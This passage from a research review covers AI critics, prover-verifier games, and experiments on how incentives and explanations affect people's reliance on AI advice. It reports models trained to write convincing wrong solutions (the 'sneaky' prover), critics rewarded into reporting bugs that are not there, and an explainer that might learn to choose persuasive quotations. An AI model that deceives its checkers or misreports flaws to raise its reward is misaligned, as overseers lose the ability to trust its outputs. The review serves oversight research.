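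Both CriticGPT and an untrained ChatGPT critic caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of such answers, though part of the difference may be because the critic chose which answers were reviewed again.

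In an automated evaluation, critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the reward was less reliable because contractors agreed less about critiques when nobody had told them what the bug was, though a more obvious explanation is that these critics saw too few errors. Inserting a bug gives the developer both a wrong case and a known answer to grade against, and the known answer may matter just as much.

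The team did measure decisions in one side experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to tell a working solution to a hard programming problem from a failing one, so half the solutions were wrong. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had needed many attempts per problem to get a working solution, and they suspect that a single critique was too little effort to find the flaws in the failing ones.

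More recent work can use failed attempts as its wrong cases. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whole sessions of work by coding agents, using unit tests to determine whether the work is correct. The model earns +1 for approving work that passes or rejecting work that fails, and −1 otherwise. These equal rewards favor neither approval nor rejection only if about half the sessions pass. If 80% failed, a model that rejected everything would average +0.6.

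### Provers told to help or to deceive

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a model produce its own errors. The model, called the prover, solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles, chosen at random with equal probability. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Because only the sneaky role rewards wrong answers, a helpful prover gains nothing by being wrong on purpose, whereas the speaker in LACIE could have gained by it if errors had been given extra weight.

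In each round, the researchers also trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Without this balancing, the verifier would have seen fewer errors as the helpful prover improved. The later sneaky solutions also gave it harder errors to learn from.

Over successive rounds, human checkers with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The researchers warn that the finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot that may have been flawed. If that finding holds, the method leaves the developer with a model that can write convincing wrong solutions on request.

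### How manufactured errors differ from real ones

Assigned errors can be easier to catch than a model's own errors. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it. They think this is because a model makes its own mistakes on hard questions, while random assignment puts wrong answers on easy questions too. A judge's b from a balanced consultancy may therefore overstate how many real errors the judge would catch.

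Inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in OpenAI's comparison, although people had already caught every natural bug in that set. The two sets also contained different kinds of bugs, and CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques the types of error that were rare among the inserted ones. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, compared with 63% on natural bugs.

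Even so, some of the skill carries over to natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT caught more of them, and made fewer spurious complaints, than a ChatGPT model that had a similar amount of training on ordinary data. They suggest training models to insert bugs, which should produce errors closer to those that models make, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could do this.

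### Critics that report bugs in correct code

A critic rewarded for finding errors may report errors that aren't there. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than human reviewers. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, so they made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone, though still more than people working without it.

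In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured how this depends on the reward. They trained two small models on Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single inserted fault. The model could call a function correct, or call it buggy and give an input that makes it fail. A confirmed bug earned a reward, and the verdict "correct" earned the same smaller reward whether or not it was true, to imitate tests that miss bugs. The table shows how many of the correct functions each model still called correct, with one training run per entry.

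| Training | Qwen coder | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Confirmed bug earns about 2.7 to 2.8 times as much | 79% | 78% |
| Confirmed bug earns about 4.1 to 4.2 times as much | 45% | 52% |
| Buggy functions only, confirmed bug earns 1.7 times as much | 0% | Not tested |

The first three rows below the heading use the balanced set, and the two trained on it ran for 100 steps. When trained on buggy functions only, the coder called every correct function buggy within 30 steps. Learning to call faulty code buggy makes a model more likely to say the same of correct code, and only correct examples in the training set counteract this. When a confirmed bug earned only about 1.3 times as much, both models erred in the opposite direction, reporting bugs in at most 20% of the faulty functions. An equal mix therefore does not make the reward safe by itself, and a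 large bonus for finding errors can cancel its benefit.

Requiring a checkable demonstration of each bug keeps the critic from being rewarded for imaginary ones, but such a demonstration is harder to arrange for a diagnosis or a loan decision. Keeping correct cases in the training set and penalising false alarms on them works wherever the developer knows the right answer.

### Judges who expect half the cases to be wrong

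*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday use is often a consultancy, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But the model in everyday use is usually right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this difference from their equal split of right and wrong cases, which they chose partly to make consultancy comparable with debate.

In a balanced test, a judge might decide correctly in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. If the judge behaves the same way with an AI that is right 90% of the time, they will still be correct in only 80% of cases, while someone who always follows the AI will be correct in 90%.

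The correction is simple if the judge states a probability. Suppose a judge who learned from an equal mix thinks a piece of advice is 30% likely to be right, or odds of 3 to 7. If 90% of the advice is actually right (p = 0.9), the real starting odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 27 to 7, or 79%, so the judge should follow the advice. Software can make this adjustment for a model judge. People are less likely to make it reliably, and how often they see errors may also change how carefully they look.

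Another option is to keep the model's own mix of right and wrong answers and give the two groups equal weight in the score. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic decide whether to agree, and a weaker model judge the solution. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each score combines how many of those solutions the judge identified with how often that verdict was correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rejected plain accuracy because it rewards a judge that defaults to one verdict. If 90% of the solutions were right, a judge that accepted everything would have 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 47%.

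Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. The gain therefore did not come from judges becoming more likely to reject any solution. A single opening critique did as well as a longer debate. The experiment tested only judging, and no model was trained on the verdicts.

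The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic's opinion to read. In one of these pairings, a review of the judge's correct verdicts found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one.

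## Experiments that pay people for independent judgement and correct overrides

Training an explainer to expose errors achieves little if the recipient has no reason to act on them. The recipient may also check less because the AI has already given an opinion, as some judges did when they had a critic's output to read. Changing how the recipient is paid might help, but changing the explainer's reward does not.

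### When it pays to accept worse advice

*When Thinking Pays Off* starts from the payoffs that Bansal and colleagues gave their imagined user, except that a correct decision earns γ instead of 1 point. A mistake still costs β, and solving a case alone still costs λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI, and the person working alone is right with probability P_H, the average payoffs are

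accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

solve: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ.

Accepting pays at least as well as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a bank pays a loan officer £4 for a correct decision and deducts £6 for a mistake, and the officer considers the effort of studying a file equivalent to losing £1. Then λ/(γ + β) is 1/10, or ten percentage points. An officer who is right 80% of the time alone should accept any advice that is at least 70% likely to be right. If the AI is 75% likely to be right, accepting its advice is worth £1.50 on average, while studying the file is worth £1.00 after subtracting the effort. The officer is better off accepting, but the bank gets a decision that is less likely to be right. Clearer explanations or more accurate confidence figures would not help, because the officer already knows both probabilities exactly.

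The gap narrows as the stakes rise. If £100 of the officer's pay depended on each decision instead of £10, the gap would be one point. On a flat salary, γ + β is zero in money terms, so an officer who considered only money would accept everything. Only conscience, pride or fear of dismissal gives the officer a reason to check.

The proposed remedy is a bonus θ for every case that the person solves alone and gets right. It adds P_H·θ to the average payoff from solving, and the condition for accepting becomes

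P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

Setting θ = λ/P_H removes the gap. For the loan officer, θ is £1 / 0.8 = £1.25, which pays £1.00 per file on average and exactly covers the effort. Studying the file now earns £2.00, compared with £1.50 for accepting.

Removing the gap is not always worth the money. The bank pays £1 per file to raise the chance of a correct decision by five percentage points, which is worth 50p if a right decision is worth £10 more to the bank than a wrong one. The bonus makes sense when the bank has far more at stake than the officer does. If a bad loan costs the bank £1,000, the same five points are worth £50.

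The right bonus also varies with the person and the case. Suppose an easy file requires 20p worth of effort from the same officer, who would get it right 90% of the time. With the £1.25 bonus still in place, they should study it alone unless the AI is more than 99% likely to be right, so they will reject advice that is better than their own judgement. A bonus set correctly for hard cases leads to under-reliance on the AI in easy ones.

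### Three pay schemes for the same images

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 per pay scheme. Each person had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence, then chose to accept the label or solve the image themselves. The label disappeared while they solved it. The time limit gave people a reason to accept the label, since each image they solved themselves left less time for the rest.

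The AI was right on half the images. The researchers picked ten that the AI got right and people tended to find hard, ten that the AI got wrong and people tended to get right, and ten on which people and the AI did about equally well. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee. The baseline scheme paid 6p for each correct answer. The fixed bonus scheme paid 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if the person had solved the image alone. The targeted scheme also paid 3p for a correct answer, but it paid a 6p bonus for solving the image alone only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

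| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Advice accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Advice accepted where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Advice accepted where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
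| Correct answers where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far less advice, including on images where the AI was more accurate than people. Team accuracy barely changed, falling by 1.1 points with the fixed bonus and rising by 1.0 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people outperform the AI, raising accuracy there by about seven points.

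At baseline, people answered incorrectly on 50% of the images the AI had mislabelled, more often by solving the image wrongly themselves (28%) than by accepting the AI's label (22%). The targeted bonus cut accepted errors to 13% and left people's own errors at about 30%. The fixed bonus cut accepted errors to 15% but raised people's own errors to about 36%, so people solved more of these images themselves but corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

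The evidence for the changes in accuracy is weak. The paper reports that all the differences in the two overall comparisons are highly significant, with a t statistic of 5.04 for the targeted bonus. But the gain in accuracy from that bonus is only 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group, an effect of that size would ordinarily give a t of about 0.5, indistinguishable from chance. Even the seven-point gain, at 0.25 standard deviations, would give only about 1.4. The analysis weighted people by the precision of their individual results, and the tests probably counted those weights as extra participants. The fall in accepted advice is much larger, at 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations, and would be significant in an ordinary test.

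The weighting also affects the size of that fall, because it gave the most influence to people who accepted nearly all of the advice or nearly none. A plain average over the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of about 48% at baseline, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one, so the headline figures probably overstate how much the targeted scheme reduced acceptance.

The researchers attribute the targeted bonus's success to its placement, because accuracy rose significantly on images with a bonus but not on those without. However, the two gains were nearly the same, at 1.3 points and 1.0 point.

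The targeted bonus raised participants' ratings of their mental load from about 4.2 to 4.6 on a standard questionnaire (p = 0.027), while the fixed bonus left them unchanged. People on the targeted scheme also finished about two fewer images than those at baseline, though with this many participants that difference could be due to chance. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives roughly 16 correct answers in five minutes at baseline, 17 with the fixed bonus and 15 with the targeted one. An employer with a long queue of cases might therefore prefer the fixed bonus, even though it had the lowest accuracy.

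### Copying the AI's answer to collect the bonus

The model has only two choices, but participants in the experiment could also look at the AI's label, press the button to solve the image alone, and then enter the same label. The researchers paid the bonus for any correct answer entered after pressing the button, even if it matched the AI's label. If the AI was 75% likely to be right, copying its label under the fixed scheme took a couple of clicks and earned an extra 2.25p on average.

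Under the fixed bonus, people chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% at baseline and 32% under the targeted bonus. Those figures overstate how much people gamed the bonus, because someone who honestly solves an image will often agree with the AI, and people solved many more images when they had a bonus. But participants also described the tactic, including one who wrote of taking the bonus when "pretty sure and the AI backed it up".

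Results on the images where the AI does better show that the bonus led to little independent judgement. People find these images hard, and those who solved them themselves were right only about 30% of the time at baseline, but about 77% of the time under the fixed bonus (rough figures worked out from the table). At baseline, people had little reason to take over an image unless they disagreed with the AI. With the bonus, people who agreed with the AI also took over and entered the label they had just seen.

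The size of the fixed bonus may have encouraged this. The researchers set it so that solving everything alone and accepting everything would earn the same, assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds. But participants on that scheme solved more than 20 images in 300 seconds, so they spent less than 15 seconds on each, which is faster than the researchers had assumed when they set the bonus.

### Paying only for correct overrides

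A bonus for independent work rewards a right answer whether or not the AI was wrong. A bonus for correct overrides pays only when the final answer is right and differs from the advice, so copying earns nothing. It also has a direct connection to the error weight. In a two-option task, let q be the probability, in the person's own estimation, that the AI is right. With an override bonus θ, following the advice pays better when

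q/(1 − q) > 1 + θ/(γ + β).

This is the rule for an error weight of w = 1 + θ/(γ + β). For the loan officer with £10 at stake per decision, a £10 bonus for each correct override gives w = 2, and an £80 bonus gives w = 9. A developer who trains an explainer at w = 9 could therefore pay recipients a bonus that gives them the same weight. The explainer would then no longer need to exaggerate a warning to get people to act on it.

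The bonus for each error has to grow as errors become rarer. Suppose the officer always finds the error if they study the file. Studying is then worth the effort when

λ < (1 − p)·(γ + β + θ).

At p = 0.9, ordinary pay just covers the £1 of effort. At p = 0.99, studying a file avoids an average loss of only £0.10, so the bonus for each correct override must be £90 to make up the difference. The bank pays this bonus on one file in a hundred, so it costs about £0.90 per file.

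An override bonus can tempt people to reject advice on a hunch. With the £90 bonus, an officer who thinks a particular recommendation is 85% likely to be right earns £2.50 on average by following it and £9.00 by overriding it without looking further. Studying the file earns £16.50, so an officer who can settle the question does better by studying it. People are more likely to gamble when checking is slow or inconclusive, especially in two-option tasks. With 16 categories, a blind override would be right at most one time in fifteen.

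A bonus for correct overrides also gives people a reason not to report the AI's faults. An officer who notices that the AI always misreads a certain type of payslip would lose income by reporting the fault, because each new case earns another bonus. And an officer who carefully confirms good advice earns no more than one who accepts it without checking. The one clear advantage of a bonus for independent work is that it also pays for careful confirmation, but the employer has to be able to tell independent work from copying. Hiding the AI's advice until the person has answered would make that possible, but they would have to work through every case.

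### What other pay schemes have shown

A search found no experiments that pay people only for correct overrides, or charge them only for the AI errors they miss. The usual scheme pays for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, published up to November 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, and 41 mentioned only a base payment. A few added a penalty. One, for example, paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a participant paid for accuracy can earn nine times as much from the cases where the AI is right as from the cases where it is wrong. An explainer rewarded for team accuracy has the same nine-to-one incentive.

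Few of the 97 studies varied the payment to test its effect, and their results are mixed. Kaur and colleagues cite one that found rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things, so neither result rules out the other.

Higher stakes can also make people rely more on the AI. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with help from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some were paid for their own performance, and some competed in a tournament. Individual performance pay and the tournament both increased reliance on the algorithm. Experiments from 1986 and 1990, which Greiner and colleagues cite, had found the opposite, apparently because money led people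 to put in unproductive effort of their own.

The effort model predicts that higher stakes make people accept less advice, so it can't be the whole explanation for the price-estimation result. It treats solving a case alone as a burden, but some people like making their own decisions or dislike deferring to a machine, so λ is in effect negative for them. They turn down advice that is better than their own judgement, and they lose more money by doing so when the stakes are higher. An accuracy payment may therefore reduce over-reliance in people who are saving effort and under-reliance in people who prefer to decide for themselves.

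An experiment now under way varies the penalty for mistakes. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered plan to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with and without advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Each correct count earns 25 cents, and each wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. If the effort of counting is worth 5 cents to a participant, then in theory counting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least about 13, 10 or 8 percentage points, respectively. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, contains no results.

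Participants will click one button to see the AI's answer and another to adopt it, which separates consulting the advice from following it. They will also state how much they would pay for access to the AI, and Chupak and colleagues expect that amount to rise with the penalty. But the penalty is the same for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice, so it raises the stakes on every decision without giving extra weight to cases where the AI is wrong.

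### An accuracy bonus for fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, which is work that AI companies pay for. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the team's AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their full hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

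Among people who worked without AI assistance, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .302). On the sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049), which implies that it fell by about a point on the other sentences. These workers never saw the AI's verdicts, so the improvement did not come from overriding them. The sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people, and the bonus may have led them to take more care over the hard ones. The result needs repeating because the p-value is so close to .05 and the analysis included several comparisons.

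Other workers saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning and evidence. The bonus did not raise their overall accuracy either, and they still did much worse than people working alone on sentences the AI got wrong. The regression estimates imply that, with the bonus, they judged roughly 40% of those sentences correctly, against 67% for unassisted workers on the same pay. Without the bonus, the figures were roughly 42% and 61%. Jain and colleagues contrast this result with a 2023 study in which higher performance pay reduced over-reliance.

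The bonus rule may explain part of the disappointing result. A worker who is right on two-thirds of sentences and rates 14 in an hour has only about a one in ten chance of reaching 80%. Stopping after six sentences raises the chance to about one in three. The scheme therefore offered most workers a poor return on extra care and rewarded them for rating fewer sentences. Workers offered the bonus did take longer over each sentence.

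## Experiments that report right and wrong AI advice separately

Fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdict did badly when it was wrong, even with a bonus for accuracy. To find out which parts of the AI's output caused this, Jain and colleagues varied what people saw and reported accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts.

### Handing people the doubtful cases

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's answers to real users. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for crowd workers who did their own research.

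Based on those two figures alone, an employer would have no reason to keep the people. But the AI's errors clustered in sentences where its verdict varied from run to run. The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. It used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the majority vote of several crowd workers. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences it used for the test.

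Low confidence worked much like the flaw warning in the thousand-case example. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, so low confidence flagged 47% of the AI's errors and 10% of the cases it got right. As in that example, rejecting the advice on every flagged case would have lowered accuracy, and the improvement came from people looking at those cases themselves.

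### Guessing where the AI is wrong

Giving more weight to cases where the AI is wrong requires knowing which cases those are, and outside an experiment that usually means paying someone to check. Cheaper signals can replace the check, but each is unreliable in a different way.

A confidence threshold misses the errors that the AI makes consistently. In the fact-checking study, about 125 of the 236 errors were on sentences above the threshold, so no person would have looked at them. If a developer rewarded people for rejecting the verdict on all 280 flagged sentences, the reward would be wrong on the 169 where the AI was right.

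Confidence is better used to decide which answers an expert should check. A random 280 sentences would contain about 34 errors, less than a third as many as the low-confidence ones. But an explainer trained on the low-confidence errors would see none of the AI's confident mistakes, which people may be least inclined to question.

Disagreement between two models can expose a confident mistake, provided the second model doesn't share it. Suppose the first model is right on 90% of two-option cases and the second on 80%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 80% of the first model's errors. If the second model instead repeats half of the first model's errors, they disagree on only the other half. Either way, most disagreements are false alarms, because the weaker model is usually the one that is wrong.

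A record of past mistakes on similar cases is another possible signal. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) recorded the person's mistakes instead of the AI's. They argued that low AI confidence is no reason to reject the advice if the person is even more likely to be wrong.

Their participants predicted from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 unassisted predictions, software turned each participant's answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could edit. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar cases with known answers and applied the rules to them. It scored each of the ten as

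w × (1 if the rules gave the right answer, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + distance),

and averaged the ten scores to estimate how likely the person was to be right. If all ten cases are at distance 2 and the rules get eight of them right, the estimate is 65%, not 80%, because distant cases pull it towards 50%. The method therefore has little to say about a case unlike any in the record.

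In a test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at the cases that either the person or the AI got right, but not both. Comparing the person's estimate with the AI's confidence picked the right one 76.4% of the time, significantly more often than using the AI's confidence alone with a cut-off of 70% (66.7%, p < .05). The comparison still picked the wrong one in almost a quarter of these cases.

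A larger experiment, with 289 usable participants, tested whether the estimates improved decisions. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 cases. People who worked alone were right 72.1% of the time, and people who saw the AI's advice with its confidence were right 72.0% of the time. The averages were nearly equal because people who saw the advice agreed more with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

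Three other groups received advice that depended on the comparison. The first saw both estimates. When the software rated participants above the AI, the second group had to answer before seeing the advice, and the third saw only an explanation, without the AI's answer. The three groups' accuracy was between 75.4% and 76.7%. Compared with the group that saw only AI confidence, they followed wrong advice less often (p = .07, .017 and below .001, respectively), with no detectable change in how often they followed right advice.

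That is the pattern an error-detection reward would be meant to produce, but everyone judged the same 20 profiles. The results for wrong advice therefore come from six profiles, and the AI was confident about only two of those. Different profiles might produce different results, however many people took part.

### Nine kinds of help with the same sentences

Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output: search results, quotations the AI selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of these nine saw a one-round debate between two of the fact-checker's outputs. The table gives the main results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 42% is an estimate from the paper's regression, and the last column is the plain average of the two split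 figures.

| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all 280 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 66% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 72% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 42% | 69.8% | 64% |

Showing the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. Judged by overall accuracy alone, this help looks harmless and might seem slightly useful, but the balanced score was lower with it than with no help. Adding the AI's confidence changed little, with accuracy at 84% when the AI was right and roughly 46% when it was wrong.

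Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when people do worse with the AI than a separate group does without it. The unassisted group serves as the baseline, as a person's own first answer does in relative self-reliance, so nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. By this test, verdicts caused significant over-reliance when shown with reasoning, confidence or both. A bare verdict also lowered accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong, but not significantly.

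The verdicts did badly overall partly because the AI was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences. If it had been wrong on only 12.3%, as it was over the whole set, and people's accuracy on right and wrong cases had stayed the same, team accuracy would have been about 81% with reasoning and verdicts, 77% with evidence and 70% with no help. A team-accuracy reward would then favour reasoning and verdicts, the form of help under which people caught the fewest errors. Evidence would come first only with an error weight above about 2.2. People's actual accuracy on right and wrong cases would differ on easier sentences, but the paper reports that some other forms of help beat evidence where the AI's confidence was higher.

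Only evidence raised accuracy on cases where the AI was right (p = .009) without lowering it on cases where the AI was wrong. Neither search results without selected quotations nor the debate detectably changed accuracy on either kind of case. People in the debate group had twice as much text to read as anyone else, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides.

The result for evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Its overall advantage over no help has a p-value of .023, and if nine independent comparisons had no real effects, at least one would have a p-value that low about one time in five. The claim that evidence did no harm is also uncertain. Judging by the standard errors the paper gives for similar comparisons, the true effect behind the 2.5-point gain on cases where the AI was wrong could be a loss of five or six points.

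The people who saw only evidence also had no advice to follow or override, because the AI's verdict was hidden. Jain and colleagues still sorted their results by whether that verdict was right. They acknowledge that the quotations can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. That may be the simplest explanation of why evidence did no visible harm in cases where the AI was wrong.

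### When the raters get better

To measure how much evidence could improve the combined system, the team collected more ratings from people who were given evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% reached when the people had no assistance.

Part of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the new round was open to anyone who had taken part before. In a third wave, the combined system reached 90.3% with only unassisted people.

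By then, people with evidence did no better than unassisted people, whose accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. People who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help (p = .004). In the combined system, their majority votes gave 88.9% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the votes of people with evidence.

People who are right 74% of the time have less to learn from an AI that is right 60.5% of the time than people who are right 67% of the time, so this is roughly what one would expect. But the study can't separate learning from selection, since the better raters may have been more likely to come back. The paper also reports only totals for the third wave, so they don't show whether the harm came from people following more wrong verdicts or gaining less from right ones.

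### Checking an AI that knows more

On the low-confidence sentences, people started out more accurate than the AI, an advantage that someone overseeing a stronger model usually lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this harder situation with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

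In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers tested the chatbot beforehand and chose the questions so that it was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always deferring to the chatbot's original answers would have given 75%. Talking to the chatbot multiplied the odds that people gave to its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

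Half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (73% with the arguments and 69% without). But on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less inclined to believe the chatbot in general, which alone would help on questions it got wrong.

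Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time and stuck to it, so the "AI-wrong" label did not describe the advice the person received. A reward based on the label would have credited these participants with an override that never happened. In another 40, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to find errors in a weak model, but it would fail against one that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

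The second study gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. Participants' accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without, and the difference was not significant overall or on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

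After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Careful reading of good evidence should, on average, have made people less confident in the wrong answers. But the available sources could mislead people about the same questions GPT-4 gets wrong, even if people had no bias towards the AI. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 other participants, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. This group is too small to show how much GPT-4's answers influenced people.

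### Different explanations of the same evidence

Jain and colleagues found that people did best with evidence and no verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed everyone both the AI's verdict and the evidence, and varied only the explanation. They recruited 208 people to assess eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. The AI's verdict was right on four claims and wrong on the other four, and its stated certainty was high for half of each set and low for the other half. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group read a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

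People chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In the original design, they judged whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions they read the evidence and largely ignored the AI.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
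| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gap between how often people used right and wrong verdicts, which is what matters for error detection, barely changed. People who read an explanation of the verdict used it slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with a small rise in general trust. Explanations also seem to have replaced some checking. In the control group, 83% of people opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

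Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence protects people from persuasive explanations. The results fit this idea, but the experiment can't test it because every group had the evidence. The choice between using a verdict and asking for more research also doesn't measure accuracy. A participant loses nothing by asking, so someone who always asked would never use a wrong verdict but would never settle a claim either.

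### From comparing displays to training an explainer

Reporting results separately for right and wrong AI advice shows which existing displays help people tell the two apart. It doesn't show what an explainer would learn if a developer rewarded it on the same split, because the researchers in all four studies chose or generated the displays without training them on people's decisions.

Quoted evidence illustrates the difference. The quotations in the fact-checking study came from a model that had learned to imitate and please trained raters, not to sway crowd workers. An explainer rewarded for team accuracy could learn to pick quotations that lead readers to the AI's verdict. Even on the 280 doubtful sentences, doing so would raise its reward on 169 and lower it on 111. Hiding the verdict would not remove the incentive, since quotations can imply a verdict, as the hints in the study of AI-written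 texts did. Warren and colleagues also warn that quotations taken out of context could be highly persuasive.

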